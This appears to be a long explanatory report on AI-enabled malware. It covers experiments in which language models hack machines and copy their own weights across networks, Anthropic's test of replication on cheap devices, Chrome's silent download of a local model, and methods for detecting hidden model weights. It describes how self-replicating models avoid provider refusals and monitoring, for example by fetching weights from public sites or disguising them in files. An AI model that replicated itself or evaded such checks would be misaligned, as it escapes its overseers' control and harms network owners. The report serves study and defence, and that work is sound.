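A worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, relied on a flaw chosen in advance, so patching that flaw stopped it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested whether a language model could let a worm work out a different attack for each machine.

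Their worm uses an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor. It installs a copy of the model on each infected machine that has a suitable processor. Weaker machines, such as smart devices, get only the surrounding software and send their questions to an infected machine that has the model. Because the model runs on infected machines, the worm's maker pays nothing for computing and needs no account with an AI company.

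Guan and colleagues released the worm in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines running Linux, Windows and the software of smart devices. They did this 15 times and let it run for seven days each time without human help. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be the share of the 31.3 vulnerabilities.)

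The worm also exploited three vulnerabilities made public after the model's training ended, by reading the published security advisories during the attack. Organisations often take weeks or months to install a patch, so a worm that can use an advisory within days would reach many of them before they had patched.

Earlier studies had found models of this size too unreliable for such attacks because they forget what they have discovered, repeat failed attempts and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues think the main problem was a lack of technical knowledge, which their software supplies when the model needs it. Their result therefore depends on that software, which they have not published, as well as on the model's weights.

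The researchers favoured the worm by giving every machine a known weakness of a kind common in companies, so the 62% does not predict how much of a real company's network the worm would compromise. But they deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and a criminal version might last longer on a monitored network.

### Palisade's replication tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the individual steps of replication more closely. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave a model a single instruction to break into a server, copy a complete language model to it and start that model. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

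Some models often refused, and the published success rates exclude those runs. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring what a model can do when it complies, but it changes some results substantially.

| Model | Working copies | Excluding refusals | All runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 13% of 31 | 13% of 31 |
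| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 0% of 25 | 0% of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% of 36 | 73% of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead. Their results show how well more capable models can copy a model to another machine, and the success rate has risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with 81% for Opus 4.6 nine months later.

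Breaking in was often easier than copying the model. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but it then had to hand over to a second agent, which usually failed to find the weights.

In another experiment, Air and colleagues tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread to one in the United States, then to Finland and India. Each copy had to exploit a different vulnerability. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 54 GB.

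The test conditions favoured the model. Each server had one easy vulnerability and no defences, and every machine in the chain had a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. The researchers also made the next target available under the same name each time, so the model didn't have to search the internet for victims. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less impressive results in a company with even moderate monitoring. The tests also didn't measure whether a model would try to replicate on its own initiative, since the prompt told it to.

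Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that cannot delay a release. Neither company's safety policy would apply to the Qwen models, because Alibaba publishes them.

### Anthropic's test with cheap devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which William Zhou and Daniel Freeman examined whether a model could spread among poorly secured smart devices, carrying its weights and an inference engine with it. Many households have such a device, but few own an 80 GB graphics processor.

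Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes several separate parts of the study, including one in which Qwen3.5-9B had to set up an inference engine on nine types of hardware, from small hobby boards to data-centre processors. The model succeeded on eight.

In another, the team split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Each box held two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 100-token answer would take more than four minutes. That is still about twice as fast as llm.pdf, which runs a far smaller model.

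Anthropic ran the replication test on eight simulated Android devices rather than real TV boxes, and left a debugging interface open on each, with no password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, spread the software to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without its help.

GLM-5.2, however, installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the simulated devices rather than a copy of itself. It ran on a separate server because the devices could not hold it. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Anthropic acknowledges that removing the password made breaking in trivial, and calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* adds that the company stressed it had not shown an autonomous system spreading across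 real household devices.

### Too large for the devices

The size formula shows how far apart the two requirements are. Anthropic's TV boxes had 4 GB of memory each, which is a lot for such devices. The last column assumes the weights could fill all of that memory, although Android also uses some of it.

| Model | Weights at 4 bits | What Anthropic showed | Minimum number of 4 GB boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
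| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.5 GB | Set up an engine on eight of nine hardware types | 2 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 13 GB | Ran on 15 TV boxes | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | Completed the replication sequence from a separate server | 93 |

*AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, in The Straits Times, reports that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete them all in order. So the models small enough for cheap devices could not yet replicate reliably, and the one open-weight model that could was much too large for those devices.

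The size limit that Anthropic found applies to cheap devices. Qwen3.6-27B, the model in Palisade's test, has fewer than 30 billion parameters and did copy itself, but it had to take over only one ordinary server at a time, and each server had 20 times the memory of a TV box. The limit offers much less protection to a company or university with its own graphics processors, which the Toronto worm also used.

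Anthropic expects the gap to close soon. It projects that a model with around 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026, based on how quickly small models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. The projection assumes that a general score predicts success at this task. It also does not cover speed, which may be the harder problem.

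Setting up the engine on one new device would take Qwen3.5-9B an estimated 28 to 51 hours at the speed of the TV boxes, and Gemma4-26B-A4B 71 to 150 hours. A conventional worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes. The copies would work at the same time, so if each made another every 28 hours and nothing ever failed, 21 doublings would produce two million copies in 25 days. The real pace would be slower, because many attempts would fail and owners would switch devices off. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take 6,300 years of work even at 28 hours each, but that figure is somewhat misleading because it adds together the hours of copies working in parallel.

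The computing power would also be modest. Anthropic used the example of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly Android TV boxes. If each group of 15 devices ran one copy of Gemma, the network would do about as much work as 40 Nvidia H100 processors. An attacker with money could rent that many. The advantage of the hijacked devices is that no provider could shut them all down.

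### Warning signs that disappear

To find malware like LAMEHUG, an organisation can look for connections to AI services from programs that have no reason to make them. The malware usually contains an access key, which the AI provider can trace to an account and cancel. The provider can also see the prompts, and its model may refuse to answer them.

None of this helps if the model runs on the victim's machine, because there is no key to cancel and the prompts never reach a provider. Guan and colleagues point out that no company's refusals or usage limits could stop their worm. An open-weight model may still refuse, as the largest Qwen model did in most of Palisade's runs, but the attacker can try again as often as necessary without losing an account.

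The weights are harder to conceal. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports from Anthropic's study that internet providers could look for large files passing between devices on home networks that do not normally communicate. The providers could then disconnect infected customers. When the Mirai worm infected cameras and routers, this kind of quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice.

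Instead of copying the weights from another infected machine, a worm can download them from a public site. In some of Palisade's runs, the model found that it could get them from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested this. On a network where people work with AI, such a download would look ordinary. A worm can also leave most machines without weights, as the Toronto worm does, so that the traffic between machines is mainly short questions and answers. Inference still takes up memory and processor time on at least one machine.

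### Weights in malware outside the laboratory

LAMEHUG, the clearest case of real use, does not carry its own model weights, and neither do PROMPTFLUX and CLOSEDQUORUM. The worms that carried a model were all experiments. This is too little evidence to conclude that no attacker has used one in a real attack. Investigators find AI malware partly by searching for the addresses of AI providers, so they are more likely to notice a program that calls a remote model than one that carries its own.

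None of these programs hid a model in a font, document or image. The experimental worms had little reason to, because they already controlled the machine when they installed the weights and could start an inference engine without a host program. Disguising the weights might still help an attacker get them past a file scanner.

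## Chrome's weights.bin: a model installed with ordinary software

Chrome can install a language model in the background along with its ordinary updates, whereas the experimental worms had to break into a computer first. In early May 2026, the computer scientist Alexander Hanff, who writes the blog That Privacy Guy, reported that Chrome was downloading about 4 GB of model weights to people's computers without asking. The weights are for Gemini Nano, a small Google model that Chrome uses to help write text, summarise web pages, organise tabs and warn about scams.

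Chrome stores these weights openly, in a file named weights.bin in a folder named OptGuideOnDeviceModel, and supplies the engine that runs them. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), a page for web developers, mentions versions with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. By the size formula, 4 GB is enough for the larger version at 8 bits per weight.

### Hanff's evidence

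Hanff found the file by accident. That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* explains that he had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac on 23 April for a privacy audit of 100 websites. A script opened each page and waited five minutes, and no person typed or clicked anything. By 29 April the profile contained 4 GB of weights.

macOS keeps its own log of the files that programs create, change and delete. According to this log, Chrome created the folder at 16:38:54 on 24 April, unpacked the weights about eight minutes later and moved them to their final location at 16:53:22. The whole process took 14 minutes and 28 seconds. Chrome's own records for the profile listed the computer's graphics memory and one validation attempt, so Chrome had apparently measured the hardware and run the model once.

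This is good evidence that Chrome installed the model without any action by a user, but it does not show whether a website or Chrome itself started the download. The user has no chance to decide in either case. According to Google's developer page, a download begins when a website first calls one of Chrome's built-in AI functions. In a new profile with scam detection turned on, it can begin when a site merely checks whether the model is available. Hanff's script was visiting many sites in a new profile, and any of them might have triggered the download. Hanff points instead to the Chrome setting OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload, which suggests that Chrome can also start the download by itself.

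### What journalists found

Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* confirmed the main points. Its reporter found the file on one Mac but not on a second Mac or a colleague's laptop. The file then appeared on the reporter's personal laptop shortly after a Chrome update. The reporter deleted the folder from the first Mac, and the file came back several minutes later.

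Other checks suggest that Chrome installs the model only on some computers. In *Google Chrome has been silently pushing a 4GB AI model to your device without asking*, Sims looked at two Windows 11 computers that were a few years old, and neither was eligible for the model. Checks on so few machines cannot show how common the file is, but they do show that not every copy of Chrome comes with it.

Hanff wrote that Chrome treats a user's deletion as a mistake to correct. HotHardware's *Google Chrome Accused of Secretly Installing 4GB AI Model* offers a more innocent explanation, that Chrome was repairing what looked like a damaged installation because the AI feature was still on. Its reporter turned the feature off in Chrome's experimental settings, and the file disappeared for good. Both accounts describe Chrome restoring the deleted file, and they differ mainly about Google's motives.

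### Google's response

Google answered that none of this was new. In a statement to 9to5Google (*Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI*, 2026), the company said it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, that the model detects scams without sending data to the cloud, and that Chrome removes it when a computer runs low on resources. Google also told Ars Technica that the model had always been about 4 GB (quoted in the discussion *Chrome browser installs 4GB AI model w/o consent?*). Whether a computer gets the model depends on factors including its hardware, the user's account and the websites they have visited. New computers therefore keep receiving it, and their owners may think Google has only just introduced it.

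Google also said it had begun in February to add an off switch to Chrome's settings. ARY News' *New Google Chrome setting lets you remove on-device AI for scam detection* had described the switch while it was still in Canary, Chrome's test version. Hanff's claim that home users could only change experimental settings or uninstall Chrome was therefore too broad, but it was true for some users. 9to5Google found the switch on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome.

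*Google révèle discrètement la vérité sur les téléchargements de l'IA embarquée* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026) reports that Google added four sections to its help page between 29 July and 1 August. These give the fullest explanation, covering which devices are eligible, when Chrome downloads the model, how this works with several users or devices, and what companies can control. *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI models* (Kerns, 2026) reports that a computer needs about 20 GB of free space, an unmetered connection and sufficient performance. The model itself takes up only about 4 GB. The help page also warns that deleting the files by hand does not prevent another download.

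Google had published much of this earlier, but not for ordinary users. Web developers could read in October 2025 how Chrome chooses, updates and deletes the model, and administrators already had a setting to block it. 9to5Google pointed out that Google even advised developers to tell users how long the download would take. A user who looked at the disk would have found a folder name that means little outside Google. Hanff calls the name deliberate obfuscation, but it is probably an internal project name that nobody expected users to see.

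Google also controls the model after installation. Chrome can replace it with a new version while the user is working, and can delete it to free up space even while a website is using it.

### How many computers, and how much carbon dioxide

Hanff's report also contains estimates that received much of the attention, and these are far less certain than the log. Google does not publish the number of computers that have the model. Hanff assumed 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion, and calculated the emissions from one download as follows:

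4 GB × 0.06 kWh per GB × 0.25 kg of CO₂ per kWh = 0.06 kg of CO₂

That gives 6,000 tonnes for 100 million computers and 60,000 tonnes for 1 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the source for the energy figure gives a range of 0.04 to 0.10 kWh per gigabyte. The whole range would widen the result to between 4,000 and 100,000 tonnes, before allowing for differences between countries' power supplies. The calculation also assumes that energy use rises in proportion to the data transferred, but network equipment uses much of its power whether or not anyone is downloading.

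Hanff's comparison with cars is wrong by his own figures. He equates the middle estimate of 30,000 tonnes with the annual emissions of 6,500 cars, a figure Engadget repeated. But his references give about 1.3 tonnes a year for an average car, so the equivalent would be about 23,000 cars. The 0.06 kg for one computer is what such a car emits in about 550 metres.

Hanff's estimate may be too low because it covers only a single download. According to Google's developer page, every update downloads the complete model again, so the total grows with each new version.

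### The complaint under European law

Hanff's main legal argument rests on Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, the European Union law behind cookie banners. The article requires a company to get a user's consent before it stores information on the user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has explicitly requested. The rule applies even if the information is not personal. Hanff argues that the weights are information, that Chrome stored them without consent and that the browser works without them.

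Google could reply that people expect a browser to protect them from scams, and that browsers download many other files without asking. But the exception is narrow. Chrome also runs on computers that never receive the model, such as the two that Sims checked, so the model does not seem strictly necessary for browsing. Google's argument would be stronger for a user who had turned on a feature that needs the model.

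Hanff also cites the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and by default to collect no more than they need. This argument is less direct because the weights contain no record of the computer's owner. Hanff relies instead on Chrome's measurements of the hardware and on text that users may later give the model.

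Google has defended the model as a security feature that processes data locally, and has noted that users can turn it off. Hanff replied on That Privacy Guy that the law requires users to opt in, so a chance to opt out afterwards is not enough. Google did not address that point in its statement to 9to5Google.

Not all of Chrome's AI features run locally. The "AI Mode" button in Chrome 147's address bar sends the user's queries to Google's servers and does not use Gemini Nano, though someone who knows about the 4 GB file could easily assume the opposite. Hanff later reported that Google had deleted from Chrome's settings a promise that the local model sent no data to Google's servers. The deletion does not show that Google began collecting the data. A website that uses the model can read the answer and send it anywhere, so the promise may have been too broad to cover Google's own sites.

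No regulator appears to have announced an investigation into the Chrome download. Hanff mentioned possible criminal complaints, but the list of his posts on That Privacy Guy's *GTA 6, player profiling and the law* includes no formal complaint against Google over Chrome. The list does include a formal complaint to Malta's data protection authority against the AI company Anthropic, whose desktop program had added a file to several browsers without users' permission.

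That case shows how a complaint about Chrome might proceed. According to That Privacy Guy, the Maltese authority passed the GDPR part to Ireland, where Anthropic has its European company, and declined to investigate the ePrivacy part because Anthropic is not established in Malta. Google's European company is also in Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) has an inquiry into the personal data used to develop PaLM 2, an older Google model, but it does not cover Chrome.

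### Finding, blocking and removing the model

For someone who knows about the model, getting rid of it is fairly easy.

| Task | Home user | Administrator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find it | Look for weights.bin in Chrome's data folder, or open `chrome://on-device-internals` | Search all managed computers for the file |
| Remove it | Turn off "On-device AI" under Settings, then System | Set Chrome's policy to "Do not download model" |
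| Stop it from returning | Leave the setting off | Keep the policy in force |

On a Mac, the file is in the Library folder, which macOS normally hides. Letem světem Applem's *Mizí vám z Mac volné místo?* (2026) warned in September that the switch might still be missing on some computers. Users without it can use Chrome's menu of experimental settings, but the names there are confusing and can change.

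AI features in Chrome that do not rely on local models may continue to work after the model is removed, according to Google's support page, quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. A user who turns off the local model for privacy may therefore lose the scam detection that runs on the computer and keep the features that send text to Google.

Administrators can block the download by setting the GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings policy to 1, which also makes Chrome delete any model already downloaded. If the policy is set to 0 or not set, Chrome downloads the model automatically. *Disable Automatic Download of GenAI Mode in Google Chrome* explains how to apply the policy across an organisation with Intune, Microsoft's tool for managing computers.

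Some administrators did this long before Hanff's report. The US Defense Department's security rules for Chrome, reproduced in Tenable's *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled*, require the value to be 1. STIG Viewer (2025) listed the requirement in May 2025, with instructions for checking the value in the Windows registry. Home users can change the registry too, but few would know which value to add.

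### Why the presence of weights proves little

Other common programs also store models. Microsoft documents the same policy for its Edge browser, which also downloads a model automatically by default. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features built into recent Macs, takes up about 7 GB, according to Cuevas in *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model Files*. Other people install models on purpose, and more models are becoming available for ordinary computers. Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model is designed to run* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops with 16 GB of memory.

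Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, of which 2,000 have model weights from a browser and two others have malware that carries its own weights. A search for model files would flag 2,002 computers, and only about one in a thousand of them would have the malware. Investigators would soon stop looking at the alerts. The company could reduce the number of alerts by using the policy to block browser models, which would also make any remaining weights more suspicious.

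An attacker can name any file weights.bin and put it in Chrome's folder, so ignoring every file with that name would be a mistake. Knowing which program wrote the file is more useful than knowing its name. In Hanff's case, the macOS log recorded temporary folders with Chrome's identifier. An administrator can also compare the file's checksum with that of a copy from a trusted computer, but both computers must have the same version of the model, and Chrome gives different versions to different hardware.

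An attacker can also use legitimate weights. The PromptLock prototype could use a model that the victim had already installed in Ollama, but few people have Ollama. Many more have Chrome, and any website can use it to run Gemini Nano on an eligible computer. With 2 to 4 billion parameters, the model is probably too weak to plan an attack, but it could reword a scam message for each victim without contacting an AI provider.

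## Finding an embedded model by scanning files and watching computers

An administrator can find Chrome's model by searching for its file name. Weights inside a font, a PDF or a program have no file name of their own, so a scanner has to examine the file's contents, or somebody has to notice the model running. The closest research on scanning files concerns polyglots, which are files valid in two or more formats. Koch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory carried out the first survey of polyglots in real attacks and built tools to detect and clean them. The polyglots they found contained ordinary malware and no language models.

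### Four ways to combine two files

Koch and colleagues use a classification by the researcher Ange Albertini:

- In a stack, the second file follows the end of the first.
- In a parasite, the second file sits inside a comment in the first, which programs for the first format skip.
- In a zipper, each file sits inside the other's comments.
- In a cavity, the second file fills unused space in the first, such as the padding between two parts of a program.

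Stacks are the simplest to make. They suit ZIP archives, which programs read from the end. A llamafile, for example, has a ZIP archive at its end. Zippers are rare because few pairs of formats have suitable comments.

Between November 2022 and January 2023, Koch and colleagues searched security reports for polyglots that attackers had used. They found 15 attack chains (sequences of steps that lead to an infection) and 30 sample files. In one chain, the victim opens a Windows help file and sees a harmless window. Meanwhile, the help file starts another Windows program to read the same file. That program skips everything it doesn't understand until it reaches a second script, which launches the banking malware IcedID.

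Many security products first identify a file's format and then apply only the checks for that format. Koch and colleagues cite a 2020 test in which four commercial products detected none of 199 malicious files, each of which was both a JPEG image and a Java program. The products probably treated the files as images and never examined the Java part, though Koch and colleagues say they cannot prove this. In an older study by Jana and Shmatikov, files with an ambiguous format got past 20 of 36 malware detectors. Checking every file against every format would prevent this, but Jana and Shmatikov thought it would take too long.

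The weakness seems to persist. Kaspersky's *A dangerous matryoshka* (2026) reports that most security products ignore a file's extension and judge the file by its beginning. In one attack, a file began as a PDF but had a .doc extension. Most scanners treated it as a PDF, while Office applications opened it as a document with malicious macros. Kaspersky sells security software and gives no test results, but it says that products differ and advises companies to test the ones they use.

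### How good the polyglot detector is

Koch and colleagues trained a neural network, PolyConv, to recognise polyglots from a file's raw bytes, and compared it with existing tools. They scored the tools by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that are polyglots) and recall (the share of polyglots that the tool flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best existing tool, polyfile, scored 93.32%, and PolyConv scored 99.20%. A tool that never raised a false alarm but missed one polyglot in eight would score 93.3%. The existing tools mostly failed in this way, missing many files although their alarms were usually correct. The gap was wider when a tool also had to name every format in the file, with the best existing tool scoring 83.74% and PolyConv 99.47%.

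These scores are a poor measure of false alarms, because about 96% of the test files (213,109 of 223,084) were polyglots. If the scores cover the whole test set, a program that called every file a polyglot would reach an F1 of 97.7% and beat all the existing tools. In that case, PolyConv could have found every polyglot and still got its score while wrongly flagging a third of the ordinary files. In a company's email, almost no files are polyglots, so the false alarm rate would matter far more than it did in the test.

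No other group appears to have published a test of PolyConv. The conference version of the same work, *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (Koch, Oesch and colleagues, 2025), reports the same figures.

### Why a polyglot detector can miss a model

Even a perfect polyglot detector would miss llama.ttf and llm.pdf, because each is valid in only one format. It would also miss the GPT-2 workbook and a photograph with weights in its last bits. Of the cases so far, only llamafile and trholding's combined PNG and PDF are polyglots.

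PolyConv could miss even those. Koch and colleagues collected files in 13 formats, including images, programs, scripts and archives but no fonts, PDFs or Office documents, and they do not promise good results on other formats. PolyConv can also read only a limited amount of each file, so it won't read the second format if the first takes up the whole limit. Reading the beginning and end of a large file would find the archive at the end of a llamafile, but would miss anything in the middle.

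A correct alarm would show only that a program also contains a ZIP archive, as many harmless installers do. An analyst would still have to open the archive to find the weights.

### Signatures of model formats

A more direct check is to search the whole file for the marks of a known model format, such as the letters GGUF. Four letters alone are weak evidence, because four bytes have about 4.29 billion possible values, so a 4.29 GB file of random data contains this sequence about once by chance. The scanner should also check that a plausible header follows, such as one with a known version number.

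This check would find the weights in an unmodified llamafile. It would miss the weights in llm.pdf unless the scanner decoded the base64 text first. Compression and encryption also hide the signature. A scanner can usually undo common compression methods, but it can't undo encryption without the key.

The model's vocabulary is a second clue, because few other files contain a list of thousands of words and word fragments. It can also reveal models whose formats have no known signature. Compression and encryption also hide the vocabulary, and an ordinary spelling dictionary could cause a false alarm.

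### Size and structure

Encryption barely changes a file's length, and compression shrinks quantised weights very little because they look almost random. A scanner can therefore check a file's size even when it can't read the contents. A model with 200 million parameters takes 100 MB at 4 bits per weight, so the scanner can look for files that are unusually large for their format. A one-page PDF form of 180 MB is suspicious, as is a 60 MB font with only Latin letters.

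A program's large size is weak evidence that it contains a model. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* notes that a single program can exceed 40 GB and that malware authors pad their files to slow inspection. A scanner that skips large files to save time would also skip most embedded models. Checking file size also fails if someone splits the weights among many normal-sized files.

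A scanner can also check a file for parts that are unusual for its format. The host program has to find the engine, so the labels that identify it have to stay readable even if the weights are encrypted. HarfBuzz looks for a table named `Wasm`, and a PDF viewer looks for JavaScript. A scanner can look for the same labels. Encrypting the whole document with a password would hide the labels, but then the recipient needs the password.

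The table shows what these checks should find in the known cases, judging by how each file is built. Nobody appears to have tested whether a scanner finds the models in these files.

| File | GGUF signature | Size | Structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| llamafile | Present | Large, but some ordinary programs are larger | ZIP archive after a program |
| llama.ttf | Probably absent | Very large for a Latin font | `Wasm` table |
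| llm.pdf | Absent until decoded | Very large for a form | Script with a huge block of text |
| GPT-2 workbook | Absent | 1.25 GB | Ordinary numbers and formulas |
| Photographs with hidden weights | Absent | Normal for each file | Nothing unusual |

Flagging every PDF that contains a script would also catch legitimate order forms. A better rule would flag scripts that contain tens of millions of characters of encoded data, which an order form doesn't need. The workbook is harder to distinguish from legitimate files, since large financial spreadsheets also consist of numbers and formulas.

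### Statistical patterns in the weights

Weights also leave patterns in a file's bytes, even when they aren't stored in a known format. A program usually stores a 32-bit weight as four bytes, with its sign and rough size in the last one. For any weight between 0.0078 and 2, positive or negative, that byte can have only 8 of its 256 possible values. Most weights in a typical model are small, so every fourth byte in a long stretch of the file usually has one of the same few values. Few kinds of text or compressed image have this pattern.

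Quantised weights have a different byte pattern. The simplest 4-bit scheme in llama.cpp stores a 2-byte scale and then 32 weights in 16 bytes, so the pattern repeats every 18 bytes. The scales resemble one another, while the bytes between them vary much more. A scanner could look for this too, but it would need a rule for each common scheme.

A simpler measure is entropy, which describes how evenly the 256 byte values occur:

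entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of bytes with a particular value, and the sum runs over all the values. The result is 0 bits per byte if every byte is the same and 8 if all values are equally common. Base64 text cannot exceed 6, because it uses only 64 characters. Encrypted data comes very close to 8, but so do ZIP archives and many photographs. High entropy where a format normally has text or tables is suspicious, but it does not show that the data is a language model.

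Encryption removes the patterns completely, and good compression removes most of them. Even in files that are neither encrypted nor compressed, a check for these patterns would raise false alarms, because audio recordings, scientific data and 3D graphics also consist of long lists of numbers. Other neural networks, such as the small ones a photo editor uses to remove noise, would also trigger it. There appears to be no published test of how well such a check would distinguish language models from all of these.

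### Rebuilding the file

A content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) tool reads the content that a format should contain, writes it to a new file and discards everything else, without trying to recognise a model. Koch and colleagues built ImSan, a CDR tool for images, which loads a picture with a common image library and saves it again without its metadata. This removes anything after the end of the image or inside a comment.

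They ran ImSan on 392 image polyglots chosen at random from their collection, and it cleaned all of them. They checked each cleaned file by hand instead of relying on their own detector. Rules for finding extra content in images, written for the widely used pattern-matching tool YARA, had worked less well, finding 82.08% of the image polyglots with an F1 of 90.15%. These figures imply that almost every alarm was correct, so the rules may still be useful where a company has to check files very quickly.

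Koch and colleagues did not test commercial CDR products or other formats. A tool that removes scripts from PDFs should remove both the engine and the weights from llm.pdf, and browsers' font sanitisers do much the same to a web font with a `Wasm` table. A llamafile is itself a program, so a tool could not remove its executable code and leave a working file.

ImSan probably also leaves weights intact when they are stored in the lowest bits of a PNG's colour values. Saving a PNG again preserves every colour value, so a tool has to change those values to remove the weights, for example by randomising their lowest bits.

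CDR removes functions from files, so forms stop calculating and spreadsheets stop updating. Koch and colleagues therefore recommend it for formats that a tool can rebuild reliably, and a detector for the rest. The CDR tool also has to open every suspicious file, and a malicious image could exploit a flaw in its image library, so they advise running the tool in isolation.

### Scanners for model files

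Some companies and model-sharing sites already scan files known to be models, mostly for malicious code. Pickle files, for example, can run code when someone loads them. These scanners are not built to find a model inside a font. They would correctly pass a harmless story model in GGUF format.

Scanners can miss malicious files because it is hard to list everything dangerous in advance. *PickleBall* (2025) examined ModelScan, which searches for a list of forbidden functions, and ModelTracer, which loads the model and records what happens. One test file wrote to the disk through functions missing from ModelScan's list. ModelTracer did not count writing files as malicious, so both scanners passed it. Another test file reached a forbidden function through a module that ModelScan allowed. ModelTracer detected this one, but only after the function had run. The researchers reported both problems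 to the scanners' developers.

*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) criticises existing scanners, including those of Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub, for relying on signatures in the same way. It proposes that a language model then check the files that pass, reading the program logic stored in each model file and looking for steps that together form an attack. This could catch code that matches no known signature, but it would be slower and would work only when the scanner can read the logic.

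Such scanners could become more relevant if they also searched other file types for weights, but they would then need a way to tell unwanted models from the many that legitimate software installs.

### The cost of a false alarm

If a company's mail filter checks 100,000 attachments a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. According to Help Net Security, an analyst may already face hundreds or thousands of alerts in a shift, and confirming that a program is malicious can take a trained analyst from hours to weeks. In one demonstration, a group of AI agents needed 46 minutes for a fairly small sample with no serious defences.

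Few fonts are larger than 50 MB and few contain a `Wasm` table, so a rule that flags only fonts with both should rarely flag a harmless one. However, it would miss smaller models, and the company would need a separate rule for each file format. Blocking the `Wasm` table is probably easier for fonts, because hardly anyone depends on it.

### What a running model does to memory

Encryption can hide weights on the disk, but the engine has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. A running model therefore shows signs that the file may not. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the processor has to read nearly all of them each time. This sets an upper limit on speed:

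maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the processor can read from memory in a second. An ordinary laptop can read about 50 GB. A model with 9 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 4.5 GB, and the processor has to read all of it for each token, so the model can write at most about 11 tokens a second.

| Model | Read per token | Maximum speed at 50 GB/s | Read for a 100-token answer |
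| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million parameters at 8 bits | 15 MB | 3,300 tokens a second | 1.5 GB |
| 135 million parameters at 8 bits | 135 MB | 370 tokens a second | 13.5 GB |
| 9 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 11 tokens a second | 450 GB |

The largest model would stand out on a laptop. It takes up at least 4.5 GB of memory, and at full speed it uses nearly all the memory bandwidth, reading the same data in the same order about every 90 milliseconds. A video player mostly reads new data for each frame. Many scientific programs do read the same data repeatedly, but few office computers run them.

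Smaller models are much less conspicuous. The 15-million-parameter model may fit in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, in which case hardly any of this traffic reaches main memory. Models that use only some of their weights for each token also read less than their size suggests. At 4 bits, Laguna-S-2.1 reads about 4 GB of its 59 GB per token.

The pattern also changes while a model processes its prompt. The engine can process many prompt tokens in one pass through the weights, so the calculations take longer than reading the weights. A monitor that recognises only the steady pattern of generating an answer would miss this stage, which may be most of the computation if the prompt is long and the answer short.

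The slowest embedded model, llm.pdf, is the hardest to detect from memory traffic. It takes 5 seconds to read 135 MB of weights, which is 27 MB a second, or about 0.05% of the laptop's memory bandwidth. But it keeps a processor core busy, for about 10 minutes in the earlier example of a short question and answer. A monitor would have to look at processor use to find this model and at memory traffic to find a faster one.

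### Recognising a neural network from the outside

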